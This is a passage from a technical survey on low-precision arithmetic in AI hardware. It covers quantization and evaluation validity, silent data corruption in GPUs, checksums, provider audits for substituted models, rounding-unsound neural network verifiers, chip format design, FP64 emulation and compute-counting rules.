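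NVIDIA's results include one measure related to truthfulness, the rate at which the model avoids making up an answer when it does not know the right one. This rate fell from 78.7 percent in BF16 to 75.5 in NVFP4, while the share of correct answers stayed about the same. The 4-bit model could therefore be worse at judging when it is likely to be wrong. But in the earlier test of five sizes, the rate varied between 51.6 and 54.1 percent with no clear trend, and the version with the fewest bits did best. NVIDIA attributed that 2.5-point variation to chance, and the 3.2-point drop in the finished model is only slightly larger.

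Neither comparison includes a proper test of calibration, which would check whether answers the model gives an 80 percent probability are right 80 percent of the time, before and after conversion.

An evaluation of a model in BF16 applies to a 4-bit version in service only if someone has compared the two on the behaviour in question. The comparison should use the same tasks, prompts and software for both versions, and repeat the runs to measure the noise. For agents, it should also count failed tool calls.

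The same model file can run at different precisions on different GPUs, so users cannot always tell the precision from the file's name. NVIDIA released a single NVFP4 version of Ultra for two generations of GPUs. It runs with 4-bit activations on Blackwell and 16-bit activations on Hopper, so an evaluation on one does not automatically apply to the other.

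## Telling faults and substituted models from rounding error

A customer who pays for a model in BF16 may be getting a 4-bit version, and a chip with a hidden defect may return wrong numbers without warning. One way to check for either problem is to repeat the calculation elsewhere and compare the results. But two working chips can return slightly different results because they add numbers in a different order or belong to different generations. The checker therefore has to tolerate small differences, and any fault or substitution whose effect falls within that tolerance goes unnoticed.

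### Chips that return wrong numbers

Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that produces a wrong result without a crash or an error message. Manufacturing defects and wear are common causes. Error-correcting codes protect a chip's memory, but not the circuits that do the arithmetic.

Large training runs encounter such faults regularly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and that Google estimated one case every week or two while training Gemini. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) traces several sudden jumps in the loss to a single faulty GPU.

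The most detailed counts come from ByteDance. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Meta's figures work out to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but they include only faults that interrupted training. Most of the ByteDance incidents set off no alarm in the training software.

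Testing chips before a run misses many defective ones. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared before the GPUs went into service, while 40 percent appeared after about a year. Some GPUs got a given calculation wrong every time, others only once in 100 million attempts. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues report a higher detection rate, about 70 percent, for NVIDIA's diagnostic suite, but it takes several hours per GPU.

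Engineers can easily mistake these faults for software bugs or unstable training. In one case, ByteDance started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in six of them, at different steps, and the cause turned out to be a defective GPU. In another, a fault corrupted the count of tokens assigned to each expert. The program crashed later, at a correct line of code, with an error about mismatched array sizes.

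### Fifteen faulty servers

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained the same models on them and on healthy servers. They compiled the program so that it always added numbers in the same order. The healthy servers then produced identical results, bit for bit, so any difference on a faulty server came from the fault.

In the forward pass of the attention layers, the worst server computed an average of 2.9 percent of the values incorrectly, while several servers computed them all correctly. Some of the wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100. The effect on training was much smaller, since the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1 percent of the gradient's size.

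During 2,500 steps of pretraining, the loss on the faulty servers was practically the same as on the healthy ones, but the weights drifted apart, at similar rates on most servers regardless of how frequent the faults were. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault only starts the drift, and that the training task determines how fast it grows. A harmless rounding difference would presumably start a similar drift, so diverging weights are not evidence of a defect unless the calculation is deterministic.

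They also fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on six sets of questions. Most of the models did about as well as those from healthy servers, and their answers differed no more than if the training data had been in another order. But one server produced models that scored zero on two of the six sets. On one of these sets, the loss had jumped too close to the end of training to recover.

### One flipped bit

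The damage from a single wrong bit depends on the bit's position and the number format. The table shows how flipping the highest exponent bit changes 0.5.

| Format | Exponent field before | Exponent field after | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 01111110 | 11111110 | 2¹²⁷ ≈ 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 01110 | 11110 | 32,768 |
| E4M3 | 0110 | 1110 | 128 |

BF16's wide range, usually an advantage, makes this error far larger. *MPGemmFI* (2023) predicted larger deviations in BF16 than in FP16 or TF32, because BF16 has the highest ratio of exponent bits to significand bits. Flipping the last significand bit instead would turn 0.5 into 0.504 in BF16, a change no larger than rounding can cause.

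With the exponent bits numbered from 0, flipping bit j multiplies a normal number by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if it was 1. The exceptions are flips that produce infinity, NaN or a subnormal number.

In block-scaled formats, a bit flip in a scale can do much more harm than one in an element. In MXFP4, flipping the top exponent bit of the shared scale changes all 32 numbers in the block by a factor of 2¹²⁸. A scale of 1/2 becomes 2¹²⁷, and a scale of 1 becomes NaN, which makes the whole block NaN. A flip in one of the 4-bit elements affects only that number, whose magnitude can't exceed 6 times the scale. In NVFP4, flipping the top exponent bit of a block's E4M3 scale usually changes 16 numbers by a factor of 256, but a flip in the FP32 tensor scale could change the entire tensor by a factor of 2¹²⁸.

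In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in the BF16 inputs of matrix instructions while training a model with 60 million weights. Flips in the sign, the significand and the three lowest exponent bits had no measurable effect on the final loss. Flips in the next two exponent bits, which change a number by a factor of 256 or 65,536, raised the loss, and flips in the top three produced NaNs. Faults in the backward pass did more harm than faults in the forward pass, and in some cases raised the size of the gradient from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹. The faults were much more frequent than in real training, so the experiment shows which bits matter but not how much damage to expect.

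An error's immediate effect on the loss can be a poor guide to its lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped four bits at a time in many numbers within two small models. Errors in the attention values and feed-forward layers caused the largest jumps in the loss, but later training mostly repaired the damage. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Xia and colleagues therefore compute the queries and keys twice and only monitor the size of the other activations.

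They also repurpose loss scaling, an old technique, to limit the harm from flipped bits in gradients. A BF16 gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent field 01101011. The fifth bit from the right is 0, and flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times too large. If the program first multiplies the gradient by 2¹⁶, the field becomes 01111011, and flipping the same bit, now a 1, makes the gradient 65,536 times too small. This is much less harmful because the update loses only one gradient's contribution. Together, these protections slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent.

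### Checksums for matrix products

A checksum can reveal an error in a matrix multiplication without repeating the whole calculation. Take the product

`[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]`

where semicolons separate the rows. The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. The program can also compute these sums another way. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by this pair gives 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93. If a fault turns the 22 into 26, the first row adds up to 45 instead of 41.

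*V-ABFT* (2026) describes a second checksum that locates the error. It multiplies each entry by its column number before adding. In the example, the plain sum is 4 too high and the weighted sum is 8 too high, so the error is in column 8/4 = 2. For large matrices, computing both checksums takes far less arithmetic than computing the product.

With floating-point numbers, the two sums rarely agree exactly even if nothing is wrong. The classical test reports a fault only if

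`|Cw − A(Bw)| > K × u × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖`

Here C is the computed product of A and B, w is a column of ones, K is the length of the dot products, u is the unit roundoff, and ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. The left side is the largest mismatch in any row.

The theory behind this threshold assumes that K × u is at most 0.01. For dot products of 4,096 entries, K × u is about 0.0002 in FP32 but 16 in BF16. When Ma and colleagues tried the test in BF16, it raised false alarms on healthy servers. In FP32 it raised none, but it regularly found errors on only one of the 15 faulty servers. They suggest that the errors may have been too small to detect, that the extra work may have made faults rarer by lowering the load on the chips, or that the faults may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. Zheng and colleagues observed that the units for complex mathematical functions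 fail more often than the matrix units, which supports the last explanation.

The matrix unit usually adds in higher precision than BF16, so most of the rounding error comes from storing the result. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) warns that this error can hide faults from a checksum over BF16 output. Suppose a row has 4,096 results between 1 and 2. Each has a rounding error of up to 0.004, and if the errors are random, their sum is typically about 0.14. The checksum would then miss a fault that changes one result from 1.5 to 1.6.

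*Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) replaces the theoretical threshold with a measured one. It extrapolates from about 80 million row mismatches in fault-free BF16 products to a threshold that should cause one false alarm in a million matrix products.

Lei and colleagues combine a threshold with a second run of any suspicious operation. Their checksums use the accumulator's high precision, and a mismatch marks an operation as suspicious. The system repeats that operation later, when the GPU would otherwise be idle, and compares the two results bit by bit. A false alarm therefore leads only to one repeated operation and doesn't stop the training run. The system slowed training on about 10,000 GPUs by 0.86 percent, and after it was introduced, other tests found only one more case.

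### Comparing results bit by bit

In a large training run, many copies of the model process different data, average their gradients and apply the same update, so their weights should stay identical. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes regular checks on the Laguna language models that compare hashes of the weights, short fingerprints that differ if the weights do. These checks also exposed bugs in the training software. But Altenbernd and colleagues point out that such comparisons miss faults in the forward or backward pass, because averaging spreads a corrupted gradient to every copy and the weights still match.

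To find such faults, Zheng and colleagues give two halves of the cluster the same data and compare hashes of the numbers that pass between groups of layers. Training runs 3 percent slower during the search. The comparison requires deterministic training, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01 percent. Determinism slows model serving much more, presumably because training batches usually have a fixed shape.

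*SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, runs every operation twice. It limits the slowdown to 3 to 14 percent on up to 32 GPUs by using idle GPU time and calculations that training already repeats to save memory.

### Auditing a provider

Many companies serve the same open models, and a company can save money by quietly using fewer bits per number. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by recomputing a provider's answers with a trusted copy of the model. An auditor can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating it.

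Random sampling makes the comparison harder, since an honest provider can return different answers to the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues therefore require the provider to use a known random seed. Inference programs such as vLLM choose each token by adding a random number to every candidate token's score and taking the highest total. The auditor can use the seed to reproduce these random numbers, and more than 98 percent of an honest provider's tokens then match the auditor's exactly.

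When the provider's token doesn't match the auditor's, the auditor records how far its total is below the highest total. If the auditor's best token has a total of 14.30 and the provider's token has 14.25, rounding could explain the difference of 0.05. A difference of 3 is much more suspicious. The auditor averages these differences over many tokens and compares the average with the range from honest systems.

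The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each figure is the probability that a sample from the altered system looks more suspicious than one from the unaltered system, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

| Change by the provider | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 97.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit KV cache | 83.2% | 92.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
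| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 52.8% | 55.6% | 62.4% | 76.9% |

Differences between honest systems limit what the test can detect. When the provider and auditor used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change. But one honest BF16 system running different inference software had an average difference of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit model. These averages leave out tokens that the auditor's sampling settings ruled out. Karvonen and colleagues excluded this software from the honest range. If they had included it, much more heavily quantized models would have passed the test.

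Comparing activations reveals a substitution sooner than comparing tokens, because activations differ even where the tokens match. In a second method, the provider uses a random projection to compress each token's activations to a few numbers, and sends those numbers with the answer. This method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens.

*TOPLOC* (2025) had earlier proposed a similar fingerprint based on the largest activations, and reports that it detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. But Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold fails to detect quantization. With thresholds adjusted to each case, TOPLOC worked but needed more data than the newer method. To detect an 8-bit KV cache with near certainty on matching GPUs, TOPLOC needed 0.56 bytes per token and the newer method 0.28. When the provider used an A100 and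 the auditor an H200, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token and the newer method 7.25.

Neither fingerprint proves that the claimed model wrote the text. A provider could generate an answer with a cheaper model and then run the claimed model over it to get the expected activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would remove the savings, but by their own figures, processing a finished text is several times cheaper than generating it.

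*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, with answers generated on computers that the developers did not control. Validators checked the answers with TOPLOC, which can check them up to 100 times as fast as they are generated. Validators can also check only a random sample, since operators who don't know which answers will be checked risk a penalty on each one.

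In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0, where the auditor and provider don't need to share a random seed. Groq's results were close to BF16, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra put an older set of instructions around the user's prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. Such an audit can show that a provider's system differs from the reference, but not why. A dishonest provider could also use the full model only for requests at temperature 0. The auditor needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot audit closed models this way.

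If both sides use batch-invariant kernels and the same hardware and software, the auditor can demand identical results without a tolerance. *Verde* (2025) extends this to training. Several parties, at least one of which must be honest, carry out the same job, and a referee settles any disagreement. The method uses a library of reproducible operations, because otherwise two honest parties could disagree. *CertiSum* (2026) notes that, for MXFP4, following the standard does not guarantee identical results.

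Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust anyone or repeat the calculation, but they are far too slow. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one system takes 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove a single forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 41 days.

### Proofs that assume exact arithmetic

Rounding can also invalidate mathematical guarantees about a neural network. Programs called verifiers try to prove such guarantees, for example that no small change to an image will change a classifier's answer. Many verifiers assume the network uses exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds the results of its calculations.

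Suppose a network computes

`(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216`

and answers "cat" if the result is above 0.25 and "dog" otherwise. In exact arithmetic the result is x, so a verifier can prove that the answer is "cat" for every x between 0.4 and 0.6. But FP32 numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart. The deployed network therefore rounds the sum back to 16,777,216, gets 0 and answers "dog" for all these inputs.

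Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that such failures occur in practice. For an already trained network, they efficiently found inputs that violated a guarantee from a complete verifier, which can in principle settle every case. They also constructed networks that produced wrong results from an incomplete verifier, which computes bounds and may be unable to decide some cases.

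Some verifiers guard against rounding errors in their own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. These bounds contain the exact result, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that they may not contain the result computed by the deployed system. In the example, a 64-bit verifier would correctly find that the exact result is x. The network would also answer "cat" in 64-bit arithmetic, or in FP32 if a compiler subtracted the two large numbers first. An attacker can therefore build a network that behaves well during verification and differently after deployment. Szász and colleagues built such networks, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

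According to Jia and Rinard, a sound verifier can either model the deployed arithmetic exactly, including the format, rounding and order of addition, or allow for the largest possible rounding error. With an exact model, the proof covers only that configuration. With the second approach, the error allowed for a sum of n products is roughly n × u times the sum of their absolute values, and the network's highest-scoring answer must stay ahead by more than the resulting error. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees for deployed networks take significantly more computation than guarantees about exact arithmetic.

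Low precision makes the second option harder. If every addition in a sum of 4,096 products rounded to BF16, n × u would be 16, which is too large for the bound to be useful. Accumulating in FP32 makes the bound much tighter, but the verifier must use the accumulator's true precision, which is only 14 bits in Hopper's FP8 units.

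## How chip designers decide which formats to build

Every format a matrix unit supports takes up chip area, even when a program isn't using it, so designers have to choose which formats are worth the area and how fast each should run. NVIDIA raised the peak rate of 4-bit arithmetic by half between two versions of its Blackwell chips, the GB200 and the GB300, and cut the rates of 8-bit integer and FP64 arithmetic by about 97 percent.

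### What a multiplier costs

To multiply two binary numbers, a circuit combines every digit of one with every digit of the other. A multiplier for n-bit significands therefore needs about n² one-bit products, so its area grows roughly with the square of the significand width.

| Format | Significand bits, with the implicit 1 | Width squared | Relative to E2M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 53 | 2,809 | 702 |
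| FP16 | 11 | 121 | 30 |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 | 16 |
| E4M3 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| E2M1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The exponents contribute little to this, because the chip only has to add them. If the weights are powers of two, the chip needs no multiplier, because it can shift the other number instead. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) cites circuit simulations in which multiplying by shifting, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, took 42 percent of the energy of an integer multiplication.

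As formats get narrower, the other parts of the unit shrink more slowly than the array that multiplies the significands. *Jack Unit* (2025) reports that this array takes up 73 percent of the area of a BF16 multiplier but only 54 percent of an FP8 one. A complete unit also has to align the products, add them and normalise the sum. In a conventional floating-point unit analysed in *TransDot* (2026), the multiplier accounts for only about 30 percent of the area, and the shifters that align and normalise are the other large part. *The AetherFloat Family* (2026) reports an area of 1,018 square micrometres for an E4M3 multiply-add unit, and 681 for an experimental 8-bit format with one fewer significand bit.

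Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, estimate the amount of logic from the widths of the fields. For a format with x exponent bits and y stored significand bits, handling one product takes roughly

- `(y + 1)²` for the multiplier
- `n × log₂ n` for the shifter that aligns the product
- `n` for the adder

Here n, the width of the aligned numbers, is the smaller of 2^(x+1) + 2y and 24. Integers need no alignment, but all of their bits go into the multiplier.

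| | E4M3 | 8-bit integer | E2M1 | 4-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 16 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| Aligner | 110 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Adder | 24 | 16 | 10 | 8 |

The rows count different kinds of logic gates, so adding up a column does not give a circuit's area. Chen and colleagues weighted the gates by their size and energy use, then added an FP32 accumulator and the circuits that apply the block scales. At equal throughput, block-scaled 8-bit integers used 79 percent of the area and 63 percent of the energy of MXFP8. NVFP4 used 54 percent of the area and 55 percent of the energy of MXFP8. These estimates come from a model that leaves out wiring, registers and the conversion of numbers to low precision.

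### Peak rates on Blackwell

*DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) lists NVIDIA's stated peak rates for racks of 72 GPUs. Dividing by 72 gives the rates per GPU, in trillions of operations per second.

| Inputs | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| FP8 and FP6 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| BF16 and FP16 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 8-bit integers | 5,000 | 167 |
| FP64 | 40 | 1.4 |

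An E4M3 multiplier takes up a quarter of the area of a BF16 one, but FP8 runs only twice as fast. One reason is that the chip also has to deliver inputs to the multipliers fast enough. On the GB200, the arithmetic rate in teraflops times the bits per value, including scale factors, is about the same for BF16 (2,500 × 16 = 40,000), MXFP8 (41,250) and NVFP4 (45,000), so the same data paths can serve all three. On the GB300, the figure for NVFP4 is 67,500, so at full speed the matrix units need about 1.7 times as many input bits per second as in BF16, unless they reuse each input more often.

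Real programs don't always reach these rates. Mazumder and colleagues multiplied square FP4 matrices on the B300, the GPU in the GB300, using NVIDIA's own library. They reached 48 percent of the stated peak with 8,192 rows and 52 percent with 16,384. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran report 3,850 trillion operations per second for FP8 and 7,700 trillion for FP4 on a B200, about 96 percent of the peak they calculated, but another table in their paper lists both rates at half those values.

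### Why whole programs gain less

Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds in BF16, 70 of them for matrix products. If NVFP4 makes the products six times as fast, they take 12 milliseconds and the step takes 42, so it runs 2.4 times as fast. Doubling the NVFP4 rate again would save only another 6 milliseconds, so a designer may then gain more by speeding up the 30 milliseconds of other work.

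Part of the remaining time goes into converting activations to NVFP4. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* explains that a separate conversion kernel adds a round trip to memory, which can offset much of the gain in small layers. The usual remedy is to fuse the conversion into the multiplication kernel. Huawei's Ascend 910B has a similar problem. According to *Multi-Scale Dequant* (2026), the chip's matrix units perform up to 256 trillion operations per second in 16 bits and twice that with 8-bit integers, but type conversions run on separate, slower vector units.

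Softmax, the step in attention that turns scores into weights, needs exponentials, which the matrix units cannot compute, so faster 4-bit multiplication does not speed it up. NVIDIA also doubled the rate at which the B300 computes exponentials. The third limit is communication between chips. This was a bottleneck for Thinking Machines Lab, whose pretraining ran only 8 percent faster with NVFP4 in the forward pass.

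### Integers or floating point

When a whole row of numbers shares one scale, floating point handles outliers better than integers of the same width. This advantage shrinks when each small block has its own scale, because the block scales already account for most of the variation in magnitude.

At 8 bits, integers divide the range from zero to the block's maximum into 127 equal steps, while the widest gaps in E4M3 are a fourteenth of the maximum. E4M3 has finer spacing only for numbers below about a fourteenth of the maximum, where even the integers' rounding error is small compared with the block's large values.

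Chen and colleagues use the crest factor, which is the largest magnitude in a block divided by the block's root mean square. It is about 1.5 for the four numbers 13, 10, 5 and 0.4. In their analysis, block-scaled 8-bit integers are more accurate than MXFP8 when the crest factor is below 7.55. They measured weights, activations and gradients in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the average crest factor was at most 4.26 with blocks of 32. On these tensors, the energy of the rounding error was about eight times smaller with integers than with MXFP8. The integers also gave smaller deviations from BF16 on all 12 language models they tested, which had 0.6 to 235 billion weights.

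At 4 bits the threshold falls to about 2 for blocks of 32, and MXFP4 beat integers on all 12 models. NVFP4 also beat integers that used the same blocks and scales. After a Hadamard transform, which spreads out outliers, those integers beat NVFP4 on all 12 models. This is weaker evidence for integers than it seems, because the transform made NVFP4 worse on 11 of the models. When only the integers use the transform, the paper's figures give each format six wins.

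Mukunoki says the industry moved from INT8 to FP8 for a practical reason: FP8 works for both training and inference, so a chip needs only one kind of 8-bit unit, while integers work well for inference but less well for training. Chen and colleagues dispute that integers are worse for training. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion weights on 100 and 200 billion tokens, and the loss was about 0.001 lower with 8-bit integers than with MXFP8. Those runs may be too short to settle this, because some FP8 runs failed only after 200 billion tokens.

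Chen and colleagues also had to avoid a rounding bias in the integer training. Eight-bit integers normally range from −128 to 127. The software divides each block by a scale factor so that its largest magnitude becomes 127, but in BF16 the result of this division is sometimes 128. A positive 128 is reduced to 127 while a negative one stays at −128, which biases the gradients negative. They removed the bias by not using −128.

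A chip that already has floating-point units can support integer formats with little extra hardware by reusing their multipliers. *MFSA* runs 4-bit integers through the FP8 multipliers, which are exactly wide enough, but 8-bit integers have to use the FP16 multipliers. Running INT8 at the full FP8 rate would require wider FP8 multipliers, which may have contributed to NVIDIA's decision to cut INT8 throughput on the B300. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the B300's 16-bit multipliers are wide enough for 8-bit integers and could process them 15 times as fast as the chip does.

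### Block size and scale type

NVFP4's smaller blocks and finer scales require extra circuitry in the matrix unit, which has to multiply by a new scale every 16 numbers.

Luo and colleagues compared the circuits that NVFP4 and Huawei's HiF4 need for a dot product of 64 entries. They say current matrix units need this length for 4-bit arithmetic to run at twice the 8-bit rate. Doubling NVFP4's E2M1 elements gives whole numbers (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12), so the hardware can add the 16 products in a block without aligning them. NVFP4 needs four small floating-point multipliers and four large integer multipliers to apply the scales of its four blocks. HiF4 needs only one of each because it has a single block of 64. The smaller groups within that block have one-bit scales, which the chip applies by shifting.

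Huawei estimates that its own HiF4 format adds a third as much area to an existing matrix unit as NVFP4 does and uses about 10 percent less power. Taghian and colleagues, also at Huawei, stress that they did not measure area, power or throughput themselves. They also do not claim these savings over MXFP4, whose power-of-two scales need no multiplier.

Designers have to weigh the hardware saving against the accuracy of the format. In NVIDIA's tests, a model trained in MXFP4 needed about a third more tokens than one trained in NVFP4 to reach the same loss. For a company that trains large models, the additional training could easily outweigh the saving in circuitry.

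### Accumulator width and stochastic rounding

A narrow accumulator saves area mainly in the aligners. By Chen and colleagues' formula, reducing the aligned numbers from 24 bits to 14 would halve the area of the aligners in an FP8 unit. Hopper's FP8 units add with 14 bits, though NVIDIA has not published its reasons. DeepSeek had to move partial sums to the ordinary cores because of the narrow accumulator, and NVIDIA returned to a wider one in Blackwell.

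Wide accumulators also make the matrix unit useful for other work, such as emulating FP64 arithmetic. Mukunoki calculated how many low-precision matrix products an older emulation method needs to reproduce one FP64 matrix product. For dot products of 1,024 entries in FP8, it needs 121 with FP32 accumulation and 2,809 with FP16 accumulation. At 4,096 entries, the method doesn't work with FP16 accumulation.

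Stochastic rounding to a 4-bit number uses four times as many random bits as output bits if each conversion takes 16 random bits. Designers limit this overhead by offering stochastic rounding in the conversion instructions. A converted number may be the sum of thousands of products, so rounding randomly once per result needs far fewer random bits than doing so at every addition.

Without hardware support, stochastic rounding can be slow enough to cancel the gain from faster arithmetic. But newer recipes may reduce the need for that support, since MS-EDEN needs only one random rounding for every 16 numbers.

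### How much FP64 to keep

Simulations of weather, molecules and aircraft usually need FP64, but neural networks almost never do. By the square rule, an FP64 multiplier takes as much area as about 700 E2M1 multipliers. The A100 ran 16-bit matrix products 16 times as fast as FP64 ones. On the GB200 the ratio is about 62, and on the GB300 it is 1,800. Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues (2026) write in *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* that Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation, will return to about Hopper's level of native FP64. According to Mazumder and colleagues, NVIDIA gives only an emulated rate for FP64 matrix products on Rubin.

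The emulation rests on the Ozaki scheme, which builds one precise matrix product from many imprecise ones. The second version of the scheme uses remainders. Suppose a chip has to multiply 17 by 23 but can handle only small numbers. It divides both by 7, 8 and 9 and keeps the remainders:

| Divisor | Remainder of 17 | Remainder of 23 | Remainder of their product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
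| 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The last column needs only the two small remainders. For example, 8 × 5 = 40, which leaves 4 when divided by 9. Since 7, 8 and 9 have no common factors, only one number from 0 to 503 leaves the remainders 6, 7 and 4. That number is 391, the correct product.

For matrices, the program works as follows:

1. Scale each row of the first matrix and each column of the second by a power of two, and cut the entries to whole numbers of up to 53 bits.
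2. Compute the remainders for a set of divisors.
3. Multiply the matrices of remainders on the low-precision units, with an accumulator wide enough to keep every sum exact.
4. Reconstruct the exact product from the remainders, and round it once to FP64.

Mazumder and colleagues searched for the sets of divisors that need the fewest matrix products. For dot products of 16,384 entries, the sets they found needed 16 products with 8-bit integers, 30 with FP8 and 59 with FP4. FP4 needs more because it cannot represent some small whole numbers, such as 5. Hayashi and colleagues solve this by writing numbers in base 13 with positive and negative digits, so that 5 becomes 13 − 8.

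For emulating FP64, FP4 beats FP8 only if it runs about twice as fast, and on the GB300 its stated rate is three times that of FP8. Mazumder and colleagues measured an 83-fold speedup with FP4 on the B300, which is roughly 85 to 115 trillion operations per second. This is more than twice the GB200's native FP64 peak, so the cut in FP64 hardware does little to slow large matrix products. The cut in INT8 hardware does matter, because INT8 would otherwise be the most efficient format for the emulation.

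Emulation helps less with other work, and it doesn't help at all with calculations that consist mostly of single additions and multiplications. For matrices with 8,192 rows on a B200, the steps around the low-precision products took about half the time. Accuracy can also suffer, because all the entries in a row share one scale, so an entry far smaller than the largest loses digits in step 1. Laboratories that buy chips for such programs have good reason to want native FP64.

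### What the vendors have built

NVIDIA has gone furthest towards 4-bit floating point. It removed 4-bit integers from its matrix units with Hopper, and Blackwell runs 4-bit integers no faster than 8-bit integers. AMD's MI350 series still runs INT8 at the same rate as FP8, although Mukunoki notes that AMD's launch presentation mentioned only the floating-point rates. AMD's MI350X also runs 6-bit numbers twice as fast as FP8, whereas NVIDIA's chips run them at the same rate as FP8.

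Google's Ironwood, from 2025, does matrix arithmetic in BF16 and FP8 but not in 4-bit formats. Amazon's Trainium3, from the same year, supports MXFP8 and MXFP4 at the same peak rate. A 4-bit model on Trainium3 takes less memory and loads faster than an 8-bit one, but its arithmetic is no faster.

Huawei's position is less clear. Luo and colleagues list the company among those that have adopted MXFP4, but Taghian and colleagues wrote two months later that no Ascend chip could yet calculate directly in that format. 华侨网's *华为：昇腾960芯片研发超预期* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei presented a system of up to 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, with a peak of 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in FP8 and twice that in FP4. Per chip, this is about 2,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 3,900 trillion in FP4, compared with 5,000 trillion and 15,000 trillion for the GB300. Huawei expects the first version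 of the chip in early 2027.

### Standards and regulation

The Open Compute Project's specifications standardize the stored formats but not the arithmetic. For the MX formats, the chip designer chooses the internal precision of a dot product and the order of its additions. NVFP4 and HiF4 are company formats outside these specifications.

An IEEE working group, P3109, has been drafting a standard for machine-learning arithmetic. Its drafts define a family of small formats by total width and precision. They cover storage, operations and rounding, including stochastic rounding. The draft formats have a single zero and use the bit pattern of negative zero for NaN, an arrangement that the designers of E4M3 rejected. These formats are therefore not bit-compatible with the 8-bit formats in existing chips.

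Regulators also have to decide how to count operations on narrow numbers. US export rules, as revised in October 2023, multiply a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the inputs, and use the format with the highest result. By this formula the GB200 scores 40,000 in 16, 8 and 4 bits alike, and the GB300 scores 60,000 because of its faster FP4. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and it counts a 4-bit multiplication the same as a 64-bit one. At its stated peak, a GB300 would need about 1.1 million hours for that many operations in BF16, and about 185,000 hours in NVFP4.
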